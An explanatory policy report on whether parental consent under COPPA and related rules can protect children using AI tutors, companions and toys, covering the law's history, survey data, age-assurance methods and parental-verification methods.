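# Can parental consent protect children who use AI tutors and companions?

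## What the law asks of parents, and what AI tutors and companions are

US law protects young children online mainly through parental consent. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), in effect since April 2000, a company that runs a website, app or connected toy for children must get a parent's permission before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The permission has to be "verifiable", meaning the company must use a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person giving it is the child's parent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the detailed regulation, the COPPA Rule. Lawmakers now propose requiring parental consent for chatbots that tutor minors or keep them company. How well consent will work for these chatbots depends a good deal on what Congress designed it to do.

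### The marketing practices behind COPPA

COPPA grew out of an argument about advertising. In the mid-1990s the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group in Washington, spent six months reviewing what companies had put online for children. KidsCom, a site for ages 4 to 15, required children to give their name, age, sex and email address to enter, then offered them a virtual currency, KidsCash, for further details. The Batman Forever site asked "good citizens of the Web" to help Commissioner Gordon with a Gotham Census, which included questions about which films they were likely to buy on video.

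Montgomery and Pasnik (1996), who wrote up the investigation, made two complaints. The first was that companies were collecting data from children who could not judge the consequences, and were building profiles from it. The second was that companies were manipulating children. Food companies had put Tony the Tiger and Chester Cheetah online as playmates, and an advertising executive spoke openly of the chance to "build relationships with kids". They asked for limits on data collection and an end to direct interaction between children and product "spokescharacters". Advocacy groups took both demands to the FTC, as the Los Angeles Times' *Internet Marketing to Kids Is Seen as a Web of Deceit* reported at the time.

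The complaint about data led to COPPA, and most of the law's main requirements already appear in a 1997 letter from FTC staff about the website KidsCom. The staff concluded that KidsCom had probably deceived children by offering prizes for their answers without disclosing that the answers would be used for marketing. They said that this disclosure had to go to a parent, because many of the children could not have understood it, and that a site needed a parent's consent before passing identifiable details to anyone else. They recommended no penalty because KidsCom had already begun emailing parents and asking for a signed form by fax or post before it released a child's details.

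*Privacy Online* (1998), an FTC report to Congress, examined 212 children's sites and found that 89% collected personal information. Some used "imaginary" characters to ask the questions. Only 23% told children to ask their parents first, and three sites required a parent's consent beforehand. Senators Richard Bryan and John McCain introduced a bill, which the FTC chairman, Robert Pitofsky, supported because it put parents "in control" of what websites collected from their children and what they did with it. Congress passed COPPA that year without any provision on spokescharacters such as Tony the Tiger. That omission matters more now because a chatbot with a name and a personality has much more in common with a spokescharacter than with a registration form.

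### Whom the Act covers, and why the line is at 13

COPPA covers operators (the companies that run the sites, apps, toys or chatbots) that either direct their services to children under 13 or have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13.

To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers the service as a whole, including its intended and actual audiences. The operator of such a service must normally treat every visitor as a child. The exception is a "mixed audience" service, which is directed to children but does not have them as its primary audience. Its operator may ask visitors their age and apply the Rule only to those who give an age under 13. The FTC (2025) added, in the notice of its latest amendments, that a general-audience service does not become child-directed merely because its content is suitable for children.

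Congress deliberately made the actual-knowledge trigger narrow. The original bills covered any commercial site that "knowingly" collected information from children, and federal courts interpreted that word to include constructive knowledge, roughly what a company ought to have known. After hearings, Congress substituted "actual knowledge", a far stricter standard, according to the FTC's *Children’s Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2011). An operator gains actual knowledge when, for example, a child enters an age or school grade at registration or a worried parent writes in. An operator with a general audience has no duty to investigate its users' ages. A chatbot built for everyone can therefore have many nine-year-old users, and its operator has no duty to their parents under COPPA as long as it does not know that they are children.

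The age of 13 was a compromise. *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* (Jargon, 2022) reports that Edward Markey, then a member of the House, set the limit at under 16 in his first bill. Online retailers objected because they did not want to lose the teenage market. Civil liberties groups, unusually, sided with them, fearing that teenagers would need a parent's permission to read about birth control or find help in an abusive home. The new law settled close to "under 12", which regulators had used as a rule of thumb for marketing to children since the 1970s. Markey told Jargon that the age was too young and that he knew it at the time.

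Congress also considered a weaker rule for ages 13 to 16. Operators would have had to make reasonable efforts to notify parents and let them stop the data collection, but would not have needed permission in advance. Congress dropped the idea, and in 2011 the FTC declined to revive anything like it, mostly for practical reasons. The consent process starts with the child providing a parent's contact details, and teenagers are more likely than young children to withhold them, make them up or lie about their age. Minors also gain stronger constitutional rights to read and speak as they grow older, and checks aimed at teenagers would burden adults who use the same sites. These objections all apply to requiring a 15-year-old to get a parent's permission to use a chatbot.

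Most general-audience companies declared their services closed to under-13s rather than ask parents for consent. Harvard researchers who interviewed families over five years found that parents mistook the resulting "13 and over" notices for safety ratings, like those for films. Few knew that the rule was about privacy.

### What operators owe parents, and what the Act leaves alone

Once COPPA applies, the operator must post a notice of its information practices and also send one directly to the parent. It must obtain verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses the child's personal information. Afterwards, it must let the parent review what kinds of information it holds, have the information deleted, and refuse further collection. It must keep the data secure and may not hold it indefinitely. It may not make a game or activity conditional on the child giving more information than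 the activity reasonably needs.

The 2025 amendments expanded the definition of personal information to include government-issued identifiers and biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, which matters for any product a child talks to. They also require operators to get separate consent before disclosing a child's information to third parties such as advertisers and data brokers, according to *Children’s Privacy*, an overview by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Operators had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

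All of these duties concern information. The FTC's *Complying with COPPA*, a guide for companies, states that the Act's primary goal is to give parents control over what information companies collect from young children online. COPPA sets no standard for what a product may tell a child, how long it may keep the child talking, or whether it may express affection. EPIC lists platform design and the protection of teenagers among the issues the Act does not address.

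Two hypothetical cases show the limits of COPPA. Suppose an operator obtains valid parental consent and keeps its transcripts secure, but its chatbot gives a ten-year-old dangerous advice. The operator has complied with COPPA. Other law may still apply, such as the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices or a state's chatbot statute. In the second case, a talking toy runs its model entirely on its own chip, has no internet connection, and sends no data to anyone. COPPA doesn't require its maker to get a parent's permission, whatever the toy says.

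The FTC's approach to chatbots reflects this limit. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, how they develop characters and how they make money from engagement. It issued the orders under its power to conduct broad studies, and compliance with the COPPA Rule was one of several topics they covered.

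The European Union's nearest counterpart to COPPA is Article 8 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. Like COPPA, it governs data. It covers online services offered directly to a child where the company relies on consent as its legal ground for processing personal data. If the child is under 16, a holder of parental responsibility must give or authorize that consent. Each member state may lower the age limit to as low as 13, so one app can face several limits within Europe. The company must make "reasonable efforts" to verify that a holder of parental responsibility gave or authorized consent, taking available technology into account. Article 8 does not apply where a company can rely on a different legal ground, such as the performance of a contract.

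### The steps of a consent regime

Whether the subject is a website's registration form or a chatbot, a system of parental consent has to get through the same steps:

1. Identify the child. No duty to a parent begins until the operator knows, or has to assume, that a user is a minor.
2. Reach a parent. The contact details usually come from the child, so the operator has to check that whoever answers is an adult and is the child's parent.
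3. Inform the parent of what the child will be using and what will happen to the child's information.
4. Leave the choice free, so that the parent can refuse, or agree to only part of what the operator wants, without an interface that pushes toward yes.
5. Hold the operator to the answer. Someone has to check that the company asked, and that it keeps to what the parent allowed.
6. Supervise afterwards. The parent needs to see enough of the child's later use to change the permission or withdraw it.

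When a school brings in an AI tool, the school sometimes takes the parent's place in the middle of this sequence. Each step depends on the ones before it. If a ten-year-old enters a false birth year, the service never looks for a parent, and the notice goes unread however well written it is.

### Tutors, companions, assistants and toys

An AI tutor, such as Khanmigo from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, is a conversational AI that teaches or helps with schoolwork, at home or through a school. An AI companion, such as Replika, is a conversational AI that its maker designs or its user adopts for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support over many sessions. A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a chatbot for many purposes. An AI toy, such as FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, is a physical toy with a conversational AI inside, usually with a microphone and a speaker.

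These labels describe uses at least as much as they describe machines. A ten-year-old might use a general assistant on the family tablet to learn long division in the afternoon. In the evening she might tell it that her best friend has stopped speaking to her, and it might console her and ask how she feels. The assistant would then have been both tutor and companion on the same day, under the same account and the same permission, if anyone gave one. One child said in a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, "ChatGPT is my friend." A toy can also run on the same model as a general assistant. In 2025 the toy Kumma ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that also powered ChatGPT.

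Some teenagers also use AI companions for schoolwork. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026, 70% used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 68% used general assistants for it, 14% used dedicated tutors, and 9% used AI characters like those on Character.AI. A consent rule that applies to companions but exempts homework tools would require classifying each of these products, and the right classification can change from one message to the next.

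### How many minors use them, and for what

The newest broad survey is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which questioned 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It is especially useful here because it includes children under 13, whom COPPA covers.

| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used an AI chatbot (all children) | 58% | 71% | 77% |
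| Use AI for schoolwork (AI users only) | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Use AI for questions about health or body (AI users only) | 42% | 60% | 75% |
| Use AI to practice conversation or social skills (AI users only) | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| Use AI to discuss feelings or personal problems (AI users only) | 29% | 39% | 48% |

Since 81% of children aged 9 to 12 use AI of some kind, the last row represents just under a quarter of all children that age. A service covered by COPPA should have asked their parents for consent first. Among AI users in this age group, 64% use it on their own device and 47% on a school device, so a good deal of the use happens without a parent watching.

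Estimates of how many teenagers use AI for companionship vary widely, mainly because the surveys ask different things. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents from September and October 2025. In that survey, 54% of teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives a much higher figure, from Common Sense Media's survey of 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025. According to the California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 72% of those teenagers had ever used an AI companion, 52% did so at least a few times a month, and 13% did so daily.

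The definition of a companion probably explains much of the gap. According to BusinessGhana's *Hopefully not Grok’s companions …*, the companion survey excluded homework helpers but could count ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them for personal conversation. So the 72% is not the share of teenagers with an AI friend. Pew's 12% may be low because a teenager who complains to a chatbot about a teacher might not call that emotional support. It seems safe to say that teenagers use these systems mainly for schoolwork and entertainment, and that a substantial minority also discuss their private lives with them.

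Parents know less about their teenagers' chatbot use than they might think. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only about half of parents said their teenager did.

General assistants also dominate when use is broken down by product. In the Common Sense Media survey, conducted in March 2026, 40% of children named ChatGPT as the AI they used most, 24% named one of Google's AI products, and 4% named dedicated educational tools. Google opened its chatbot, Gemini, to children under 13 in 2025, but a child who uses an assistant through an ordinary adult account gets COPPA's protection only if the company actually knows the child's age.

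## Finding out which users are children

The operator of a service aimed mainly at young children must treat every user as a child, so it doesn't need to work out which users are children. On a general assistant, which mostly adults use, nobody asks a parent for consent until someone has identified the user as a child.

### Why operators gain from not knowing

Suppose the operator of a general-audience chatbot suspects that a few thousand of its users are under 13. If it finds out which ones, it must either notify their parents and get verifiable consent, or stop collecting the children's information, which for a chatbot usually means closing the accounts. Either way it spends money and loses users. If it never finds out, it has neither duty, so the actual-knowledge standard gives it a financial reason not to find out.

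A better age check makes an operator more likely to take on duties under COPPA. The FTC's *COPPA – Enforcement Policy Statement* (February 2026) gives the example of a general-audience operator whose age-checking tool identifies a user as 11. The operator then has actual knowledge that the user is a child and must comply with COPPA. If it had instead asked for a date of birth and the child had typed a false year, it would not have had that knowledge or those duties. An operator that ignores evidence it already has that a user is a child can still face a lawsuit, as TikTok did in 2024.

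Operators have often just asked for a date of birth. FTC staff advised them to word the question neutrally, so that it doesn't give away the right answer, and to set a cookie that stops a child from going back and entering a different year. Neither precaution does much to stop a child who has heard from a friend which answer works. In 2011 Facebook told anyone who entered an age under 13, "Sorry, you are ineligible to sign up for Facebook", so a child who gave their real age learned at once that doing so had kept them out. In a Pew survey from that year, 44% of online teenagers admitted lying about their age to get into a website or open an account.

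When a child lies about their age at registration, the company also benefits because it can avoid actual knowledge that the user is a child, as boyd, Hargittai and colleagues pointed out in *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (2011). They wanted to know whether these children were deceiving their parents too.

### Parents who helped with the false age

Facebook's minimum age was 13 in 2011, but many parents said that their younger children had accounts. In July of that year, boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 US parents who had a child aged 10 to 14 at home. Of the parents of 10-year-olds, 19% said that their child had an account, as did 32% of parents of 11-year-olds and 55% of parents of 12-year-olds.

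Most of these parents had known from the start. Among parents whose 10-year-old had an account, 95% knew about it when the child signed up, compared with 88% for 11-year-olds and 82% for 12-year-olds. Among parents who knew that their child had joined before turning 13, 68% had helped create the account. Ignorance of the rule explains little of this, because 90% of the parents who had helped also reported that Facebook had a minimum age.

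Like the families in the Harvard interviews, many of these parents misunderstood the rule's purpose, and only two mentioned privacy when asked. Of those who knew about a minimum age, 35% thought it was a recommendation. Some 78% would let a child under a service's age limit sign up in at least one situation. The most common was schoolwork, which 54% accepted. A parent who hopes a chatbot will help a child with fractions has the same reason to enter a false birth year.

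The survey could not count accounts that children had hidden from their parents, though it probably missed few at the time. Pew, which asked children directly, found that 45% of online 12-year-olds used a social network, somewhat fewer than the parents in the survey reported for Facebook alone.

These parents had made the decision that COPPA reserves for parents, but without a notice of what Facebook would collect. Because Facebook believed the child was older, it also owed them none of the rights that come with consent, such as having the child's information deleted. boyd and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should avoid privacy rules based on age. Their data don't support so broad a conclusion. The parents were getting around a ban that Facebook had chosen in order to avoid COPPA's requirements, and the survey can't show how many would have used an under-13 account if Facebook had offered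 one.

### False ages in recent surveys

Fifteen years later, young children still use services that officially exclude them. According to the *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, 90% of children aged 8 to 12 use at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or more. YouTube is used by 63%, WhatsApp by 52% and TikTok by 45%. Not all of these children will have given a false birthday, because a child can watch YouTube on a parent's account or without one. Among parents, 83% knew that social media services set minimum ages, but only 32% could say that the usual one was 13. A quarter said they would let their child use social media before the minimum age.

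Ofcom also used to run a survey to estimate how many children had profiles that made them look older than they were. It has cancelled the latest round because the method is no longer feasible under the UK's new child-protection rules, according to the official notice for *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed children aged 8 to 15 and asked companies how they enforced their own age limits. It reported that most services only asked children to state their age at sign-up, and that children easily got around the limits (eSafety, 2025).

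This research is mainly about social media, but ChatGPT also begins with the age a user gives at sign-up. According to the Common Sense Media survey, more than half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot. They seem unlikely to give their age more truthfully when signing up for a chatbot than for TikTok.

### Checking documents, faces and behavior

Age assurance is the broad term for finding out a user's age. An operator can ask the user, check a document, estimate age from a face, or predict it from behavior.

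In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driver's license, usually along with a selfie so that software can match the two. This is the most precise method because it gives an actual date of birth, but it works far better for proving that someone is an adult than for identifying a child. A ten-year-old has no driver's license, so to the operator she looks the same as an adult who has no identification or refuses to show it. Payment cards have a similar weakness. A credit card can show that its holder is an adult, but it can't distinguish a 16-year-old from a 15-year-old, as Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* notes. Users can also present a document or card that belongs to someone else.

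Face estimation requires less effort from the user. Software estimates the user's age from a selfie, and the operator compares the estimate with its age limit. Small errors matter for users near the limit. An estimate two years too high would pass a 14-year-old as 16, and one a year too high would pass a 12-year-old as 13, the age at which COPPA stops applying. An operator can leave a margin, for instance by accepting people as 16 only if their estimated age is at least 18. This catches more children, but it also means more real 16- and 17-year-olds have to prove their age with a document.

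The available figures on face scans in actual use are discouraging. Pureprofile, a data company, surveyed Australian families six months after the country barred under-16s from social media accounts. It found that 31% of the children had ever gone through a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as older than 16 (AdNews, *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban*, 2026). Unlike a laboratory error rate, the second figure relies on survey answers and counts a child who passed on the fifth attempt the same as one who passed on the first.

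An age check is much easier to pass if a child can repeat it. The regulator eSafety reported in its March compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), that some platforms had let under-16s repeat the same check until it put them at 16 or over. If a single face scan wrongly passes a child 20% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of passing at least once is 49% after three attempts (1 − 0.8³) and 67% after five. Real attempts are not fully independent because the face stays the same, but a child can change the lighting, the angle or her make-up. A vendor's error rate for one scan is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the operator also limits the number of tries.

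Chatbot companies have turned to the third method, age prediction, because they already have a record of how each person uses the product. In January 2026 OpenAI began using it on ChatGPT's consumer plans to identify accounts that probably belong to someone under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The signals include the times of day an account is used, how long it has existed and the age given at sign-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT restricts material such as sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm on flagged accounts.

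The prediction can change as the system gathers more evidence. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an account may move to the teen version even after its owner has used the adult one. The owner then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Misjudged adults can do so through an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a selfie video or an official ID. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes some who resent having to give up more personal details to correct OpenAI's mistake.

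Age prediction may well make a chatbot safer for teenagers, but it has two serious defects as the first step in obtaining parental consent. First, it works only after a child has signed up and used the service long enough to leave evidence, which is why Ofcom has ruled it out for enforcing minimum ages. COPPA requires consent before an operator collects a child's information, but age prediction depends on information already collected. Second, a system that sorts users at 18 cannot by itself separate an 11-year-old from a 17-year-old, and it sends the prompt to verify to the user without involving a parent.

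### Errors per 100,000 users

The harm from an error rate depends on how many minors use the service. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, 15% of them minors, and its prediction system misses 10% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These rates are hypothetical and do not describe any company's system.

The chatbot has 15,000 users who are minors and 85,000 who are adults. The system misses 1,500 of the minors, who keep their adult accounts, and flags the other 13,500. It also flags 4,250 adults, who make up 24% of the 17,750 flagged users. The table shows two variations.

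| Assumptions | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% minors; misses 10% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 1,500 | 4,250 | 24% |
| 15% minors; stricter setting misses 5% of minors, flags 12% of adults | 750 | 10,200 | 42% |
| 3% minors; misses 10% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 300 | 4,850 | 64% |

With the stricter setting, the operator finds 750 more minors but wrongly flags 5,950 more adults, about eight for every extra minor. If only 3% of users are minors, nearly two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to adults, even though the system is as accurate as before. An operator with few young users will get complaints mostly from adults, which gives it a commercial reason to loosen the setting.

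The appeal process adds more errors. Suppose one in ten of the 13,500 correctly flagged minors passes verification as an adult, using an older sibling's ID or a selfie in which they look old enough. Those 1,350 minors return to adult accounts, which raises the total missed from 1,500 to 2,850.

The operator has not yet asked any parent for consent. If 2,000 of the 15,000 minors are under 13 and the system misses them at the same rate, it flags 1,800 of them, but only as "under 18". That probably does not give the operator actual knowledge that any one of them is under 13, so it still has no COPPA duty to their parents. It would need a second check at 13, an age when faces are hard to judge and few children have identity documents. A company that bars minors, as Character.AI does from its open-ended chats, needs only the check at 18, though it would still miss the same 1,500 minors.

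### Checking age before a parent has agreed

Until 2026, operators who wanted to check ages also faced a legal problem. A selfie or an ID is personal information. If an operator collected one to find out whether it needed a parent's consent, and the user was nine, it had already collected a child's personal information without that consent.

The FTC's February statement deals with this by promising restraint. The agency will not bring a COPPA case against an operator for collecting, using or disclosing personal information to determine a user's age without first getting a parent's consent. The promise covers general-audience and mixed-audience services, but not services aimed primarily at children, and it extends to all three kinds of check described above. The FTC set six conditions. The operator must:

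- use and disclose the information only to determine age;
- share it only with companies that it has taken reasonable steps to vet, and that have promised in writing to protect it, use it for nothing else and delete it promptly;
- keep it no longer than the check requires, then delete it promptly;
- tell parents and children clearly, in its privacy policy, what it collects for the check;
- protect the information with reasonable security;
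- take reasonable steps to determine that the method is likely to give reasonably accurate results.

It must also comply with the rest of the COPPA Rule. The FTC plans to review the Rule on this point, and its statement remains in effect until the agency amends the Rule or withdraws the statement.

The sixth condition sets no numerical threshold, so the operator in the example above can't determine from the statement whether missing one minor in ten is "reasonably accurate", or how many attempts at a selfie it may allow. The statement is also voluntary. It removes one legal risk of checking ages, but operators can keep using a date-of-birth box, and an operator that does check acquires actual knowledge and the duties that go with it. The CHATBOT Act, a bill in Congress, would not require age checks either.

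An older objection from privacy advocates and free-speech groups is that protecting children's data this way requires collecting more data. According to boyd and colleagues, Berin Szoka and Adam Thierer, then at the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a think tank, made this argument in 2009 against expanding COPPA. The objection applies to adults' data too, because an operator cannot find the children without checking everyone, or at least everyone it suspects of being a child. In *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults' Psychosexual Responses*, some young adults in the UK, where pornography sites must now check ages, said the checks made their visits feel traceable, and some turned to VPNs (software that disguises a user's location) or foreign sites. People who confide in an AI companion about a marriage or an illness have at least as much reason to dislike linking a passport to the conversation.

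The privacy objection to age checks is strongest where the operator keeps the documents, and the FTC's rules on deletion and reuse address much of it if companies follow them. The objection is weaker when made on behalf of children. An operator that skips the check still collects everything a nine-year-old types, possibly for months, and a selfie deleted the same day adds little to that.

Checking age once, on the phone or in the app store, would reduce the number of companies that handle selfies and IDs. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta wants a single age signal from the phone or app store. This would also shift much of the work from Meta to Apple and Google. Ofcom also sees a strong case for app stores and operating systems to check age, but in addition to other checks, because no single method stops all evasion.

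### What happened when Australia made platforms responsible

Australia has tried to remove platforms' incentive to avoid finding out which users are children. Since December 10, 2025, social media platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator had told them in advance that a self-declared age would not be enough. The rule applies even if a parent gives permission, so its results are relevant only to the part of a consent system that identifies children.

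The early results are modest. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the rule took effect and about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The regulator asked the children who still had accounts how they had kept them, and allowed more than one answer.

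| Reason for still having an account | Share of children who gave it |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get around the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5% |
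| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

Sophisticated evasion is near the bottom of the list. eSafety suggests that children had little need for it because so many platforms had not checked their age. Parents were also less involved than in the 2011 Facebook survey. However, the two studies used different questions, and parents have less to help with when there is no age check to get past.

An independent study published in the *British Medical Journal*, which followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over the same months, found similar results. The University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) reports that about 86% of those under 16 had used a restricted platform in the past week. Only two-thirds of the adolescents had encountered any kind of age check, most commonly a request to state their age. Depending on the platform, 15%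 to 19% had used a fake account and 9% to 29% had used someone else's. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, but the researchers saw no substantive change overall.

The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, reads the same study differently. In *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia*, it argues that platforms barely used the technology, so the rule has not had a proper test. The association has an interest in that conclusion, but the regulator's figures largely support it. Those figures do not show that the technology would have worked, however. If every child had faced a scan and close to half had passed, as in the Pureprofile survey, many would have kept their accounts.

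Some of the failure came from how platforms ran the checks, because some invited children to replace a truthful answer about their age. eSafety observed that messages on these platforms encouraged under-16s to attempt an age check even though they had already declared an age under 16.

A duty to look for children evidently needs enforcement. The platforms say they are complying, and Meta says it has removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s. In June 2026 Australia moved to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and to let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). In October the communications minister said the regulator was preparing to take Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to court, but it had not filed a case by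 October 20. The UK's experience suggests that pressure can at least make strong age checks more common. The UK began requiring stronger checks in July 2025. Among children asked to prove their age, the share who encountered a "highly effective" check had risen from 25% to 43% by January 2026, according to YouthLink Scotland's *Age Checks Helping Make Online Experiences Safer for UK Children*.

In Australia, the share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% before the rule to 33.3% three months into it. eSafety calls the increase a potential unintended consequence, and found it only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12.

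## Reaching a parent and checking who is consenting

Once an operator knows that a user is under 13, it has to reach one of the child's parents, usually through an email address or phone number that the child typed in. The operator can fairly easily confirm that an adult responded, but identifying that adult is harder. Proving that the adult is the child's parent would take something like a birth certificate, along with proof of who the child is. None of the methods the FTC has approved requires that much. They give the operator some evidence that an adult took part, and the operator then presumes that an adult the child can get to respond is probably a parent.

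### The approved methods

An operator may use any method on the FTC's list, or an unlisted one that meets COPPA's general standard for verifiable consent. Some listed methods date from the Rule's first years, including the printed form returned by fax, which JD Supra's *It's Time to Face the Music* still gives as an example. The 2025 amendments added three methods to the list. Text-plus was new, but the FTC had already approved knowledge questions in 2013 and matching a face to an identity document in 2015.

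| Method | What it establishes | How a child could get past it | Cost to the operator | Parents it excludes or puts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed form returned by post, fax or scan | That someone signed a name | Sign for the parent | Little to send, but slow and needs staff | Those without a printer or the patience |
| Payment card or online payment account | That someone can use an account that probably belongs to an adult | Borrow a card, or use their own debit card | A small fee | Those without a card, or unwilling to enter one |
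| Phone or video call with trained staff | That a person who sounds or looks adult agreed | Ask an older sibling or friend | High, because staff must be available | Those who work during staffed hours or don't speak the language |
| Identity document checked against a database | That someone has the details of a real adult's document | Copy them from a parent's wallet | A fee for each check | Those without the document |
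| Email-plus: a reply by email and a further confirming step | That someone controls an inbox | Give an address the child controls | Almost nothing | Very few |
| Text-plus: the same by text message | That someone controls a phone number | Give their own number or a friend's | A few cents | Very few |
| Knowledge questions about a named adult's history | That someone knows facts about that adult | Know, look up or guess the answers | A fee for each check | Those with thin records, such as recent immigrants |
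| Face matched to a photo identity document | That a particular adult was at the camera | Persuade another adult to do it | Probably the highest, with software and a human reviewer | Those without photo ID or a camera, or unwilling to send a picture |

Until 2025, an operator that used a payment card to verify a parent had to tie the check to a monetary transaction, so it charged the parent and often refunded the money. The FTC dropped the word "monetary" because it expected more parents to consent if they weren't charged. One of the industry programs that certify companies' compliance with COPPA called this "a step backwards". It reported that parents used the card option at most 11% of the time when they knew they would get the money back, and it warned that children under 13 increasingly have debit and gift cards. The FTC answered that the program had cited no data on under-13s with debit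 cards. But the charge also appeared on the card statement, where a parent could notice it if a child had borrowed the card. The COPPA Rule still requires a payment system that notifies the account holder of each transaction, but it is unclear what notice a parent will get when there is no charge.

The strength of a check based on knowledge questions depends on details that the Rule does not specify. The Rule requires multiple-choice questions that change each time, a "low" chance of guessing correctly, and answers that a child of 12 or younger in the household could not reasonably find out. Suppose a company asks five questions with four options each and accepts four right answers. A child who guesses at random has a 1.6% chance of passing. If she already knows two of the answers, perhaps a previous address and the make of the family's old car, she needs only two of the remaining three,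 and her chance rises to about 16%. Three attempts with new questions of the same difficulty would raise it to 40%. An operator that wants to keep the chance low therefore has to limit attempts, as it would with face scans.

Text-plus has a more basic weakness, which is that a child can give her own number and reply as her parent. The FTC refused to accept a reply to a single text for this reason, so the Rule requires an additional step, which can be a phone call, a letter or just a second text confirming the consent. The second text helps if a child grabbed her father's phone for a minute, since he will probably see the message later, but it doesn't help if she gave her own number, because both messages go to her.

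The face match is far harder to fool. Software checks that a photo ID is genuine and compares its photograph with a live picture, a trained person confirms the match, and the operator must promptly delete both images. Some commenters told the FTC that small companies could not afford the human reviewer, and the agency replied that nobody has to use this method. A successful match identifies an adult but doesn't establish that the adult is the child's parent, so a 19-year-old cousin with a driver's license could also pass.

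The FTC judged all of these methods for use with children aged 12 or younger, and several would work much worse with teenagers. The agency acknowledged that debit cards are now more widely available to teens. A 16-year-old may also know most of a parent's history and have friends who are already 18. Lawmakers who extend parental consent to everyone under 18 can't assume that a method good enough for COPPA will work well enough for teenagers.

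### Weaker checks for information that stays inside the company

Operators may use email-plus and text-plus only if they do not "disclose" children's information. Lawyers call this arrangement the sliding scale because the more widely an operator shares the information, the stronger the check on the parent must be. The FTC adopted it in 1999 as a temporary measure, expecting cheap and reliable verification within a couple of years. It later extended the measure, and in 2006 kept it indefinitely. In 2011 it proposed abolishing email-plus but kept it after companies objected.

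The scale made sense for the websites of 1999, when the worst outcomes people had in mind were a stranger contacting a child through a chat room and a company selling the child's details. The Rule still defines disclosure as releasing identifiable information to others or making it public, for example on a message board. Giving it to a contractor that supports the service's internal operations does not count as disclosure.

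The same rule applies to chatbots. A nine-year-old might tell an AI companion that her parents are divorcing and that she thinks it is her fault. The company could store this, and its chatbot could bring the subject up and shape its replies around it for the next six months. If nobody outside the company sees the information, a pair of text messages is enough to establish consent. By contrast, a site about hamsters that lets children post under their full names on a public message board must use a card, a document or one of the other stronger methods.

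The rules on AI training are also uneven. If a toy company passes children's conversations to an outside firm that uses them to develop its own AI, the FTC regards this as a disclosure that is not integral to the service, so the toy company must get separate consent. A company that trains its own model on its users' conversations discloses nothing to a third party. It must tell parents how it intends to use the information, but under the Rule's wording it could still use text-plus to get their consent. This difference favors large firms that build both the model and the chatbot.

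Some voice products do not need parental consent. The 2025 amendments include an exception for an operator that collects a recording of a child's voice and no other personal information, uses it only to answer the child's request, and deletes it immediately afterwards. A toy that answers questions and keeps no record of them might qualify, but one that stores a child's name and past conversations probably would not. The Rule rarely distinguishes between products by what they retain, but for chatbots that distinction is more useful than whether the operator discloses the information to others.

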